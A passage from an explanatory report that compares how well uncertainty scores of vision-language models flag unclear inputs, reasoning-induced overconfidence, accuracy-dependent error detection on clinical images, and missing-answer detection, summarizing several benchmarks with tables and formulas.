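Medical training did not make the scores more reliable either. The general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B is about a quarter the size of MedGemma-27B, but it was more accurate (42.4% against 39.3%) and its best AUROC was higher (65.7% against 56.2%).

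### Unclear photographs and questions

VLM-UQBench, by Wang and colleagues, covers newer models and more methods, but it measures how well uncertainty scores separate unclear inputs from clean ones.

The inputs come from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Different people often answer these questions differently, and five annotators had marked the likely reasons for each one. Wang and colleagues used these marks to form four groups:

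- 150 clean items
- 150 items with a poor image, for example a blurred one
- 150 items with an invalid or subjective question
- 122 items where image and question don't match up, mostly because the question could refer to several things in the picture

Three experts then removed items with errors or an unclear category.

Nine of the methods were developed for text models. Four of them overlap with scores that this report has already introduced: semantic entropy, P(True), perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as Average NLL does, and mean token entropy, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities. The other five are:

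- maximum sequence probability (MSP), the probability of the whole answer
- pointwise mutual information, which compares the answer's probability with and without the input
- lexical similarity, the word overlap between repeated answers
- DegMat and LUQ, which both use a second model to judge how far the repeated answers support each other

Five more methods, including VAUQ, use the image. VL-Uncertainty blurs the image and rewords the question, then measures how much the answers vary. Response SVAR measures the attention from the answer to the image, and a score taken from Dropout Decoding measures the uncertainty of individual image tokens. BICR is a small network trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal state.

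The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for telling each kind of unclear input from the clean items, in percent.

| Model | Poor image | Poor question | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85 | 89 | 80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77 | 84 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 85 | 77 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 87 | 87 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82 | 86 | 73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81 | 83 | 75 |
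| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67 | 79 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 | 76 | 71 |

Mismatches were the hardest to detect for every model except Gemma 4 12B. Among the nine general methods, semantic entropy ranked first in 15 of the 18 combinations of open model and input type. On the three Gemini models, it ranked first in only one of nine combinations, while lexical similarity ranked first in seven. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers computed semantic entropy from answer probabilities for the open models but from answer counts for Gemini. The margins of error are 4 to 7 points either way, so small leads are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

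P(True) was often higher where it should have been lower. On Gemma 4 12B, its AUROC was 29% for poor images, which means the model usually expressed more confidence about poor images than about clean ones. When Wang and colleagues added the instruction "Answer with a short phrase", the AUROC rose to 79%. A user who tested P(True) with one prompt could not assume it would work with another.

The methods designed for VLMs did not have a consistent advantage. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BICR reached 90% for poor images and 89% for poor questions, but 54% for mismatches. VL-Uncertainty mostly did worse than semantic entropy computed on the unaltered input. On Gemma 4 12B, VAUQ improved the detection of poor images from 79% to 87%, but masking random patches of the image gave 85%. The attention weights, which are meant to find the parts of the image that matter, therefore added only 2 points on that model.

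Answer length may explain part of the success in detecting poor images, because several models often refuse to answer questions about them. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the best score based on repeated answers detected poor images with an AUROC of 67% on Gemma 4 12B and 51% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini figure rises to 66% when the control uses the length of the full answer instead of its first 20 tokens. Poor questions remained detectable on all nine models, with AUROCs of 72% or higher.

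### When the input gets worse

Wang and colleagues also deliberately degraded clean questions and measured how often uncertainty rose. They used seven kinds of image change, such as blur and noise; five kinds of question change, such as typos and subjective rewording; and three kinds that disturb the match between image and question.

Scores based on repeated answers vary each time the model draws new answers, so uncertainty can rise in about half of the cases by chance. To measure this baseline, the researchers split the ten answers to each clean question into two halves and measured how often the second half had higher uncertainty than the first. A change counts as detected if uncertainty rises clearly more often than that. They applied this test to every combination of model, dataset and kind of change, using four models and the average of three scores.

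| What changes | Combinations that register | Share | Share under the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 | 70% | 57% |
| Question | 61 of 120 | 51% | 43% |
| Match between them | 16 of 40 | 40% | 18% |

The stricter test compares two full sets of ten answers to the same clean question and requires the change to stand out regardless of which set comes first. The three still rank in the same order.

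Even strong effects were absent for many inputs. Adding random noise to the image raised uncertainty for 80% of inputs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 61% on Gemma 4 12B. Rewording a question to make it ambiguous raised uncertainty for 52% to 55% of inputs on the four models, close to what drawing new samples would produce without any rewording.

The low figure for mismatches may partly reflect a weak test, because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions and no person checked that they were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a further test on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes in which every object is recorded. They edited questions so that several objects fitted the description. On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of cases in which uncertainty rose was 28 percentage points higher after these edits than after harmless ones, so the scores can respond to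 a definite mismatch.

A rise in uncertainty is also a weak sign that the answer has become wrong. Among CLEVR questions that a model had first answered correctly, the rise separated those it got wrong after the change from those it still got right with a median AUROC of 60%. Uncertainty on the altered question alone did better, at 69%. This suits practical use, because a user normally sees only one version of a question and can't compute a rise.

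All of these questions ask for free text, so the benchmark has no case that corresponds to a missing option.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The clinical study asked for the answer letter first, but many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested how this affects uncertainty estimates. It compared Qwen3-VL-8B, with and without an instruction to reason step by step (chain of thought), and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being told to.

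The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a system sends the most uncertain answers to review first, and we track the error rate among the rest. PRR divides the improvement over a random order by the improvement a perfect order would bring. It is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random.

The table compares MSP, the probability of the final answer excluding the reasoning, with agreement among ten answers. Agreement is one minus the sample consistency score, so it ranks answers the same way as that score. Each cell gives the values without reasoning, with the instruction to reason, and for the Thinking model, in that order.

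| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | PRR of MSP | PRR of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 79.3, 76.2, 77.2 | 0.71, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.22 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 55.9, 52.1, 56.0 | 0.53, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert-level questions) | 38.1, 46.0, 56.6 | 0.45, 0.12, 0.36 | 0.11, 0.43, 0.46 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6, 70.4, 80.3 | 0.43, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.68, 0.77 |

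MSP ranked errors better than agreement on all four benchmarks without reasoning, but worse on all four with reasoning. On MathVista, the Thinking model answered 80% of the questions correctly, but the probability of its answer was no longer useful for identifying which ones. Welch and colleagues state that Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B show the same trends.

On MMMU-Pro, MSP and perplexity have the same values as each other, both with and without the instruction to reason, as they would if every answer were a single letter. The instruction to reason cut MSP's PRR from 0.45 to 0.12. If the answers were single letters, MSP would rank them exactly as Label NLL does, so this drop would apply to Label NLL too.

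To compare these results with the AUROC values from the clinical study, one can convert another measure in the paper, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It is the share of all questions that end in an accepted wrong answer, averaged over every possible number of accepted answers. If $a$ is the accuracy, then:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

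The last term remains even with a perfect ranking, because a system that accepts every answer also accepts the errors. On MathVista without reasoning, MSP has an AUGRC of 0.143 at an accuracy of 0.636, which gives an AUROC of about 67%. The AUROC of MSP falls to about 61% with the instruction to reason and to about 46%, slightly worse than chance, for the Thinking model. Across the same three settings, the AUROC of agreement rises from about 64% to 83% and then 88%.

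Judged by AUGRC, reasoning can still be worthwhile for someone who uses MSP. On MathVista, the instruction to reason improved AUGRC from 0.143 to 0.126 because the model made fewer errors. The system accepted fewer wrong answers overall, even though MSP was worse at separating wrong answers from correct ones.

### Why reasoning inflates confidence

Welch and colleagues call the mechanism implicit answer conditioning. In one of their examples, the correct length is 2 inches but the reasoning concludes "3 inches", and the model assigns that answer a higher probability than it does without reasoning. The probability then measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning rather than whether the image supports it.

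Several findings fit this explanation. Reasoning raised the probability that models assigned to wrong answers as well as right ones. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers alone. Longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence, so length alone can't be the cause.

The most direct test used 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the model's answer appeared in its reasoning. Masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recomputing the probability of the same answer raised the PRR of MSP from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On MathVista, however, random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it broke up the calculations, so the test is less clear for mathematics.

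On MathVista and MMMU-Pro, where accuracy rose, the ranking may have worsened partly because reasoning fixed the errors that were easy to detect and left the hard ones. This would worsen the ranking even without inflated confidence. It doesn't explain the effect of masking or the collapse in ranking on the pet images, where accuracy fell.

Some estimates got worse, but agreement between runs became a better uncertainty estimate on three of the four benchmarks, because separate runs can reach different answers through reasoning even when each ends with high confidence. Agreement became a worse estimate on the pet images, which require recognition more than reasoning.

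Self-reported confidence, where the model says whether its answer is correct, gave mixed results. With the instruction to reason, it improved slightly on MMMU-Pro and more on MathVista, changed little on OK-VQA, and fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on the pet images. For the Thinking model, it fell on all four. Among the estimates that use token probabilities, one exception was the average negative log-probability of ten sampled answers, which gave the Thinking model a PRR of 0.56 on MMMU-Pro, up from 0.45 without reasoning.

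Agreement takes more computation in these cases because the model has to write out its reasoning ten times. Generating the ten responses in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the computation.

### Earlier tests: prediction sets and stated confidence

Kostumov and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction in an early evaluation of uncertainty in general-purpose VLMs. Welch and colleagues describe that work as limited to multiple-choice tasks without reasoning, so it could not have revealed the effect they found.

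In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) studied verbalized confidence by testing GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images they had damaged with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The three test sets contained 36 fairly easy questions, 29 hard ones from a collection of Japanese scenes, and 13 counting tasks. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

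In one example, GPT-4V was shown a photograph of a sheep with a tag on its ear and asked what was on the sheep. It mentioned the tag and gave a confidence of 95%. With mild noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

On the easy questions, accuracy typically fell slightly as the damage increased, while confidence stayed about the same. Average confidence was above accuracy for every model, kind of damage and level of severity. ECE rose with severity in all nine combinations of model and damage, though only slightly for blur and compression. The rise was clearer on the hard questions, where a straight line explained 68% to 95% of the variation in ECE across severity levels, compared with 11% to 93% on the easy ones.

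With only 29 or 36 questions, a single ECE value depends heavily on how the answers fall into confidence bins, so the trend is more convincing than any one value. Borszukovszki and colleagues also excluded refusals from both accuracy and calibration, so a model that refuses when it can't see the image avoids an error and gets a better ECE. GPT-4V had the lowest ECE overall and refused far more blurred images in the easy set than the other two models. But it also had the lowest ECE on compressed images, where all three rarely refused.

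The study did not measure AUROC, so it doesn't show how well the stated confidence separated wrong answers from right ones.

### Why the rankings differ

No score was best on every model and task in any of the benchmarks. Label NLL was usually best in the clinical study, semantic entropy on the open models in VLM-UQBench, and agreement for models that reason.

Much of the variation between benchmarks comes from what the score has to detect. Both of the larger studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its semantic entropy had an AUROC of 61% when Fazla and colleagues used it to separate wrong clinical answers from right ones, and 80% to 89% when Wang and colleagues used it to separate unclear inputs from clean ones. The images and sampling settings also differ, but detecting unclear inputs is probably easier. A model can detect blur in a photograph even when it can't detect errors in its own diagnosis,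 and it can misread a sharp scan.

The answer format also matters. Label NLL requires lettered answers, so it has no direct equivalent for free text. The closest score in VLM-UQBench is MSP, which also includes uncertainty about wording. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MSP was within 2 points of semantic entropy for all three kinds of unclear input, so the apparent disagreement between the two benchmarks partly reflects small differences in scores.

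Whether the model reasons before answering explains the remaining conflict. In both the clinical study and *The Cost of Reasoning*, token probabilities usually beat agreement when a model answers directly. The order reverses when the model reasons first. If a hospital replaced a direct-answer model with a reasoning model and kept Label NLL as its warning signal, it could get more accurate answers but lose most of its ability to anticipate errors.

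The models in the clinical study are older than the strongest systems of late 2026. Its proprietary model, GPT-4.1-Mini, dates from 2025, and the study includes no model that reasons at length before answering. VLM-UQBench includes newer models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but its results provide no evidence that newer models have better uncertainty estimates. Semantic entropy detected all three kinds of unclear input less well on Qwen3.8-27B than on the much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That comparison is rough, because the two models used different sampling programs and the researchers scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which cut off 96% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers. It also used everyday photographs, so it can't show how well the newer model would rank its errors on clinical images.

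## Why do the estimates weaken where the model is least accurate?

Label NLL reached an AUROC of 72.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-72B for eight types of image combined, but the result varied greatly by type. Fazla and colleagues report this model's results on 210 questions for each type. Accuracy, discrimination and calibration were all best on MRI, where accuracy was 69.3%. Accuracy was lowest on endoscopy (34.2%), which uses a camera inside the body, and on histopathology (32.3%), which uses microscope images of tissue samples. On these two types, ECE was near 40% for all eight scores. Label NLL had an AUROC close to 60%, and the other seven scores were below that.

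The other five types fell between MRI and histopathology, with CT and X-ray closest to MRI, then dermoscopy (magnified photographs of skin), then retinal photographs and microscopy. The order by accuracy is almost the same. For each score, the gap between MRI and histopathology was larger than the 10.8-point gap between the best and worst scores on the pooled questions.

A hospital that used the model only for histopathology could therefore not expect an AUROC of 72%. The pooled figure may be higher than the AUROC within a typical imaging type. If uncertainty is generally lower on MRI than on histopathology, separating easy image types from hard ones raises the pooled AUROC but does not help a doctor decide which of two tissue slides to check.

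Two other models had a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-Mini had its best uncertainty estimates on MRI and CT, where its accuracy was 57.7% and 47.2%, and its worst on endoscopy, where it was least accurate. LLaVA-v1.6-34B also had its best estimates on MRI, where its accuracy was 57.6%.

### How firm is the correlation?

For each of the 96 pairs of model and score, Fazla and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across the eight imaging types. A correlation of 1 would mean that AUROC rises in a straight line with accuracy, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was at least 0.5 in 74 pairs, and it was strong (0.7 or more) and statistically significant in 43. For Label NLL on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it was 0.896.

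Each correlation is based on only eight data points, one per imaging type. With so few, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a measured value of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. The data points are also uncertain. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered about 68 histopathology questions correctly and 142 incorrectly, so an AUROC of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

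Fazla and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests. If accuracy and AUROC were unrelated, about five of 96 independent tests would be significant by chance. They found far more than five, but the 96 tests are not independent. Each model's eight scores were for the same answers, and all twelve models answered the same questions. An unusually easy set of MRI questions could therefore raise many of the correlations at once.

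Clear exceptions include Label NLL on Molmo-7B, with a correlation of −0.495, and semantic entropy on MedGemma-4B, with 0.055. Of the 22 pairs below 0.5, 21 belong to the Molmo and MedGemma families. MedGemma-4B's repeated answers almost never differ, so semantic entropy is close to chance overall, whatever the accuracy. On MedGemma-27B, the correlation was −0.055 for Label NLL but 0.844 for sample consistency. Both scores were computed for the same answers, so accuracy alone can't determine how well a score works.

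Accuracy was less consistently related to calibration. Higher accuracy went with lower ECE in 52 of the 96 pairs, at a correlation of −0.5 or stronger, but with higher ECE for PRO on Qwen2-VL-7B, at a correlation of 0.715. A link between accuracy and ECE is also less surprising, because it can arise without any change in the model's confidence. If average confidence were 72% on every imaging type, it would exceed accuracy by about 3 points on MRI and 40 points on histopathology.

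### The same question in text models

Text models cover a wider range of accuracies. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They scored each response by the probability of the chosen answer letter, which ranks answers exactly as Label NLL does. The least accurate model, Falcon 7B, answered 29.1% of the questions correctly and had an average AUROC of 51.8%. The most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo, answered 86.6% correctly and had an average AUROC of 85.5%. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83.

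The twelve VLMs in the clinical study give a similar value of about 0.78 for Label NLL, calculated from their overall results. In the text models, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 and not significant.

Some text models are far from the trend:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 |
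| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by about 16 points. Mixtral was 10 points more accurate than Llama 3 8B, but its AUROC was 10 points lower.

These comparisons are between models, whereas the breakdown by imaging type compares different questions for the same model. The closer parallel in the text study is the comparison between datasets, which shows that harder questions do not always make the uncertainty estimate much worse. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 69.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 45.8% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but AUROC fell only from 71.9% to 66.6%. Across all five datasets, the correlation between average accuracy and average AUROC is weak, at about 0.24.

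The text models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without reasoning first. Reasoning can remove the link, as it did in Welch and colleagues' tests on visual mathematics.

### A ceiling set by lucky guesses

One reason for the link is that a model that often guesses will sometimes guess correctly, and even a perfect detector of guessing can't tell which guesses are correct. The following calculation is this report's own illustration of how much this could matter.

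Suppose the model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and always gets those right. It guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being correct each time. Its accuracy is then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c$$

Now suppose an uncertainty score is low for every known answer and equally high for every guess. We compare a random wrong answer with a random right one. The wrong answer is always a guess, so its uncertainty is high. The right answer is a known one with probability $k/a$, and the score then ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise the right answer is a lucky guess and the two scores tie, which counts half:

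$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{k}{a}\right) = 0.5 + \frac{k}{2a}$$

With four options, $c$ is 0.25. An accuracy of 69.3% on MRI then implies that the model can answer 59% of the questions correctly without guessing, and the ceiling is 0.93. On histopathology, it could do so for only about 10%. More than two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, and the ceiling drops to 0.65.

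The number of options, which ranges from two to five, matters most when accuracy is low. Chen and colleagues report that random guessing is 25.7% accurate on the validation set, from which the clinical study drew its questions. This is close to the 25% expected with four options. But guessing accuracy varies from 20.0% to 38.2% between clinical tasks, and each imaging type has a different mix of tasks, so it could be well above or below 25% for histopathology or endoscopy. The table gives the ceiling for three values of guessing accuracy.

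| Imaging type | Accuracy (%) | Ceiling, c = 0.20 | Ceiling, c = 0.25 | Ceiling, c = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 69.3 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Endoscopy | 34.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Histopathology | 32.3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The ceiling hardly changes for MRI but changes by 19 points for histopathology. If random guessing answered a third of the histopathology questions correctly, the model's accuracy would be slightly below chance and the formula would no longer apply.

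Real models also have partial knowledge. A model may rule out two of four options and guess between the others, which makes it right half the time on those questions. At the same accuracy, partial knowledge lowers the best possible AUROC further. For example, if the model reached 32.3% accuracy on histopathology by narrowing some questions to two options and guessing blindly on the rest, the best possible AUROC would be 0.62.

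A score can exceed the ceiling only if it identifies answers that are less likely to be right than a blind guess, such as those where a misleading option leads the model to the wrong choice. A blind guess is right at least 20% of the time on questions with at most five options, so the column for $c = 0.20$ is a safe upper limit for any mix of these questions unless the score identifies such answers.

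Label NLL's AUROC of nearly 60% on histopathology is about 5 points below the four-option ceiling, a gap within the margin of error. A better uncertainty score might therefore gain very little on these questions unless the model became more accurate.

Two of the text study's five datasets allow a rough check. A guess is right half the time on WinoGrande, where the model picks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and a quarter of the time on HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible of four ways to continue a text. The models were about equally accurate on both, at 59.3% and 58.3%, but the AUROC ceiling is 0.66 for WinoGrande and 0.88 for HellaSwag. As expected, the measured AUROC was higher for HellaSwag (0.678) than for WinoGrande (0.579), although HellaSwag's was far below its ceiling.

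Plaut and colleagues suspect that the score works less well on WinoGrande because the dataset's questions are designed to trick models. Lucky guesses could be the cause instead, or both could contribute. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 77.7% on WinoGrande. Under the ceiling formula, it would need an accuracy of at least 69% on that dataset to do so, which is plausible for a model that averaged 86.6% across all five datasets.

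On some clinical tasks, GPT-4o does about as well as random guessing. Chen and colleagues found that it was 33.9% accurate on severity grading, the type of question in the retinopathy example, compared with 32.4% for random guessing. If every question had a 32.4% chance of a lucky guess, the ceiling would be 0.53. GPT-4o was also at about chance level when naming a surgeon's action, with 22.9% against 24.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

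### Confident mistakes

A model can also be wrong because it has learned something false, such as a link between a harmless feature of a tissue slide and a disease. It will then make the same mistake on similar images, with uncertainty as low as when it is right. This systematic error lowers AUROC because some wrong answers have low uncertainty, unlike guessing, which lowers it by producing some right answers with high uncertainty.

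The next table compares three hypothetical models that each answer 40 of 100 four-option questions correctly. A quarter of the guesses are right. The uncertainty score is low for known answers and systematic errors, and high for guesses.

| Model | Known | Guessed | Systematic errors | AUROC | Wrong answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses only | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.63 | 30 |
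| Systematic errors only | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.50 | 60 |

A user who reviews all of the first model's high-uncertainty answers will catch all 60 errors but also review 20 lucky guesses. The model is safe to use with this threshold, even though its AUROC is only 0.75. With the same threshold, 30 of the second model's wrong answers go unreviewed, along with 30 right ones. The third model's score is no help in predicting errors. A user can't tell from a low AUROC alone which of these situations applies.

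Calibration helps to distinguish the possible explanations. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B guessed on most histopathology questions and its uncertainty reflected this, its confidence would be low and close to its accuracy, but its ECE was near 40%. Underconfidence alone can't explain this, because even zero confidence in every answer would give an ECE of only 32.3%. The model must have been far too confident in at least some of its answers.

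Rescaling the scores to confidences may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain it for all eight scores. For sample consistency, the rescaling gives a confidence near 0 to answers that change almost at random between runs, so high confidence means that the repeated answers mostly agreed.

The model's answers can agree even if it hasn't learned a false rule. It may have only a slight preference for one option, which the low sampling temperature amplifies, making a guess look confident. This can also explain how histopathology has both an AUROC close to the guessing ceiling and a very high ECE. AUROC depends only on order, so the uncertainty score could rank guesses slightly above known answers while being much too low for both.

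A comparison between models gives better evidence of systematic error. MedGemma-27B and LLaVA-v1.6-34B were both right about 39% of the time in the clinical study, so both have a guessing ceiling of 0.74. But MedGemma-27B's best AUROC was 11 points lower than LLaVA-v1.6-34B's, which lucky guesses can't explain. If MedGemma-27B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence under Label NLL was about 92%, so many of its wrong answers must have had very low uncertainty.

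Huy and colleagues found this kind of repeated, confident error on general images. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) describe a related risk in questions about surgery. Some uncertainty methods compare a model's answers only with each other, so answers that agree can receive high confidence even if none of them answers the surgeon's question. Carlini and colleagues propose a score that also takes the question into account.

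### Flawed and unanswerable questions

Flawed questions may also weaken the estimates. If the image is too poor to show the disease, or the label is wrong, the official answer is partly arbitrary. Grading could then mark a justifiably confident answer wrong or a poorly supported one right. These errors lower AUROC, and no uncertainty score computed from the model can predict them.

Fazla and colleagues found signs of this when they examined the responses without a usable answer. Most refusals occurred in counting, severity grading and histopathology. Several models asked for more context when they had to count lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. However, MedGemma-27B refused most often, while the LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo models never did. A refusal may therefore indicate a faulty question, or just a model that tends to refuse hard ones.

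Drawing the options from a single dataset doesn't guarantee that only one of them is right. Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with an endoscopy question whose options include polyp and ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Someone with ulcerative colitis can also have a polyp, and an image could show both. Chen and colleagues validated the generated questions and selected them by hand, which should have removed some of these cases.

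*MMBU* (2026), a newer biomedical benchmark, offers a partial test because it includes newly written questions for some of the images in GMAI-MMBench. Performance changed with the new questions, and some models gained more than others. Since the images were the same, the wording of the questions or the way of scoring them must have affected the results. The uneven gains suggest that broken questions are not the whole explanation, because a question without a valid answer should lower every model's score. Some models probably handle awkward wording better than others.

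Flawed questions are the hardest of the three explanations to measure, because a clinician would have to check each question. Guessing and systematic error are easier to tell apart. If the model is mostly guessing on histopathology, its average uncertainty there should be much higher than on MRI, and its answers should vary when the options change order. If its errors are systematic, neither should happen. The high ECE and the MedGemma comparison suggest that confident errors are a substantial part of the problem. Even without these errors, AUROC would probably stay low on the hardest images because of the ceiling.

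### What a threshold can achieve at low accuracy

Plaut and colleagues also tested how useful their score was in practice. A model earned one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one, and got zero for declining. They set the threshold for each model using 20 labelled questions. The table gives the points per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Answers everything | Declines below the threshold |
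|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7 | 60.1 | −59.9 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

The weakest models improved the most, but their gains came from declining to answer. Falcon 7B and Llama 2 13B still scored below zero with the threshold, so they would have done slightly better by refusing every question. Llama 3 8B was accurate enough, and its uncertainty estimates ranked its errors well enough, for the threshold to raise its score from negative to positive.

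Under the same scoring, Qwen2.5-VL-72B would lose about 103 points per 100 histopathology questions if it answered every one. At an AUROC of 60% or less, a threshold would have to send nearly every slide to a pathologist to avoid most of that loss.

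## How often do models notice that no listed option is correct?

Nearly every error discussed so far came from a question that listed the correct answer. Miyai and colleagues studied questions that leave it out, and named the task absent answer detection. They tested seven VLMs from 2023 and early 2024 in three ways: without any hint, with "none of the above" as a listed option, and with an instruction to answer "none of the above" if all the options are wrong.

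Their paired scoring is strict. They ask each question several times with the options rotated, and a model passes a pair only if it gets every version of both the original and the altered question right. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model passed. The accuracy column covers only the original questions, asked with a prompt that favours high accuracy, so it is a rough upper limit for the paired scores.

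| Model | Accuracy | Pairs, no hint | Pairs, NOTA option | Pairs, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 68.5 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 25.7 |
| Gemini-Pro | 72.7 | 25.7 | 40.1 | 44.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 76.7 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 38.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

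The gap between a model's accuracy and its paired score is roughly the share of questions it answers correctly when the right option is listed but gets wrong when that option is removed. For GPT-4V with a "none of the above" option, that share is about 30% of all questions, or more than a third of those it could answer.

LLaVA-NeXT-34B did much worse with a "none of the above" option than with no hint. The prompts may explain this, because when Miyai and colleagues added the option, they also told the model to answer directly with a letter. In their preliminary experiments, that instruction had made models clearly worse at rejecting unsolvable questions.

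### Video, with and without a hint

In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at Duke University (2026) ran a similar test on questions about videos. They removed the correct answer and tested three conditions. In the first, they replaced it with a NOTA option. In the second, the prompt allowed the model to answer "none of the above", but the list had no such option. In the third, the prompt asked for a letter and gave no hint that the correct answer might be missing. The table shows how often, in percent, each model noticed the missing answer on EgoSchema, a benchmark of long first-person videos.

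| Model | Accuracy on original | NOTA option | Permission | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.0 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 68.0 | 40.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.9 | 27.5 | 34.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 66.4 | 26.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 74.8 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.2 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
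| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

InternVL3-8B was the most accurate model on the original questions but chose the "none of the above" (NOTA) option in fewer than one in ten cases. On Video-MME, a broader benchmark, the rate of choosing NOTA ranged from 7.9% for Gemma3-4B to 40.9% for MiMo-VL-7B. Eight of the eleven models chose it less often than the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

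Most models did worse when they were merely permitted to answer "none" than when "none of the above" was a listed option. Qwen2.5-Omni appears to be an exception because it answered "none" to 61.7% of the Video-MME questions, but this is weak evidence that it noticed the correct answer was missing. After the first few words, most of its responses turned into made-up user questions or repeated text.

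Without a hint, no model exceeded 2.4% on either benchmark, whereas GPT-4V passed 49% of Miyai and colleagues' pairs without one. The difference is probably partly due to the prompt, since the video study's no-hint prompt required a letter from the given choices, which left a model that followed it no way to object. Miyai and colleagues also accepted answers close to the missing option. The near-zero rates therefore apply to software that forces a choice, and a doctor who asks the same question in a chat window might see more objections.

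When the correct answer was removed from Video-MME questions, models' odds of choosing "none of the above" (NOTA) were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher if they had answered the original question correctly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the published odds ratio and overall rates imply that it chose NOTA about 17% of the time after a correct original answer and 4% after a wrong one. For MiMo-VL-7B, the figures are about 51% and 23%. MiMo-VL-7B, the best open model on this test, therefore chose a wrong option on about half of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 60% for the most accurate model in Fazla and colleagues' clinical study.

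### Similar options and extra frames

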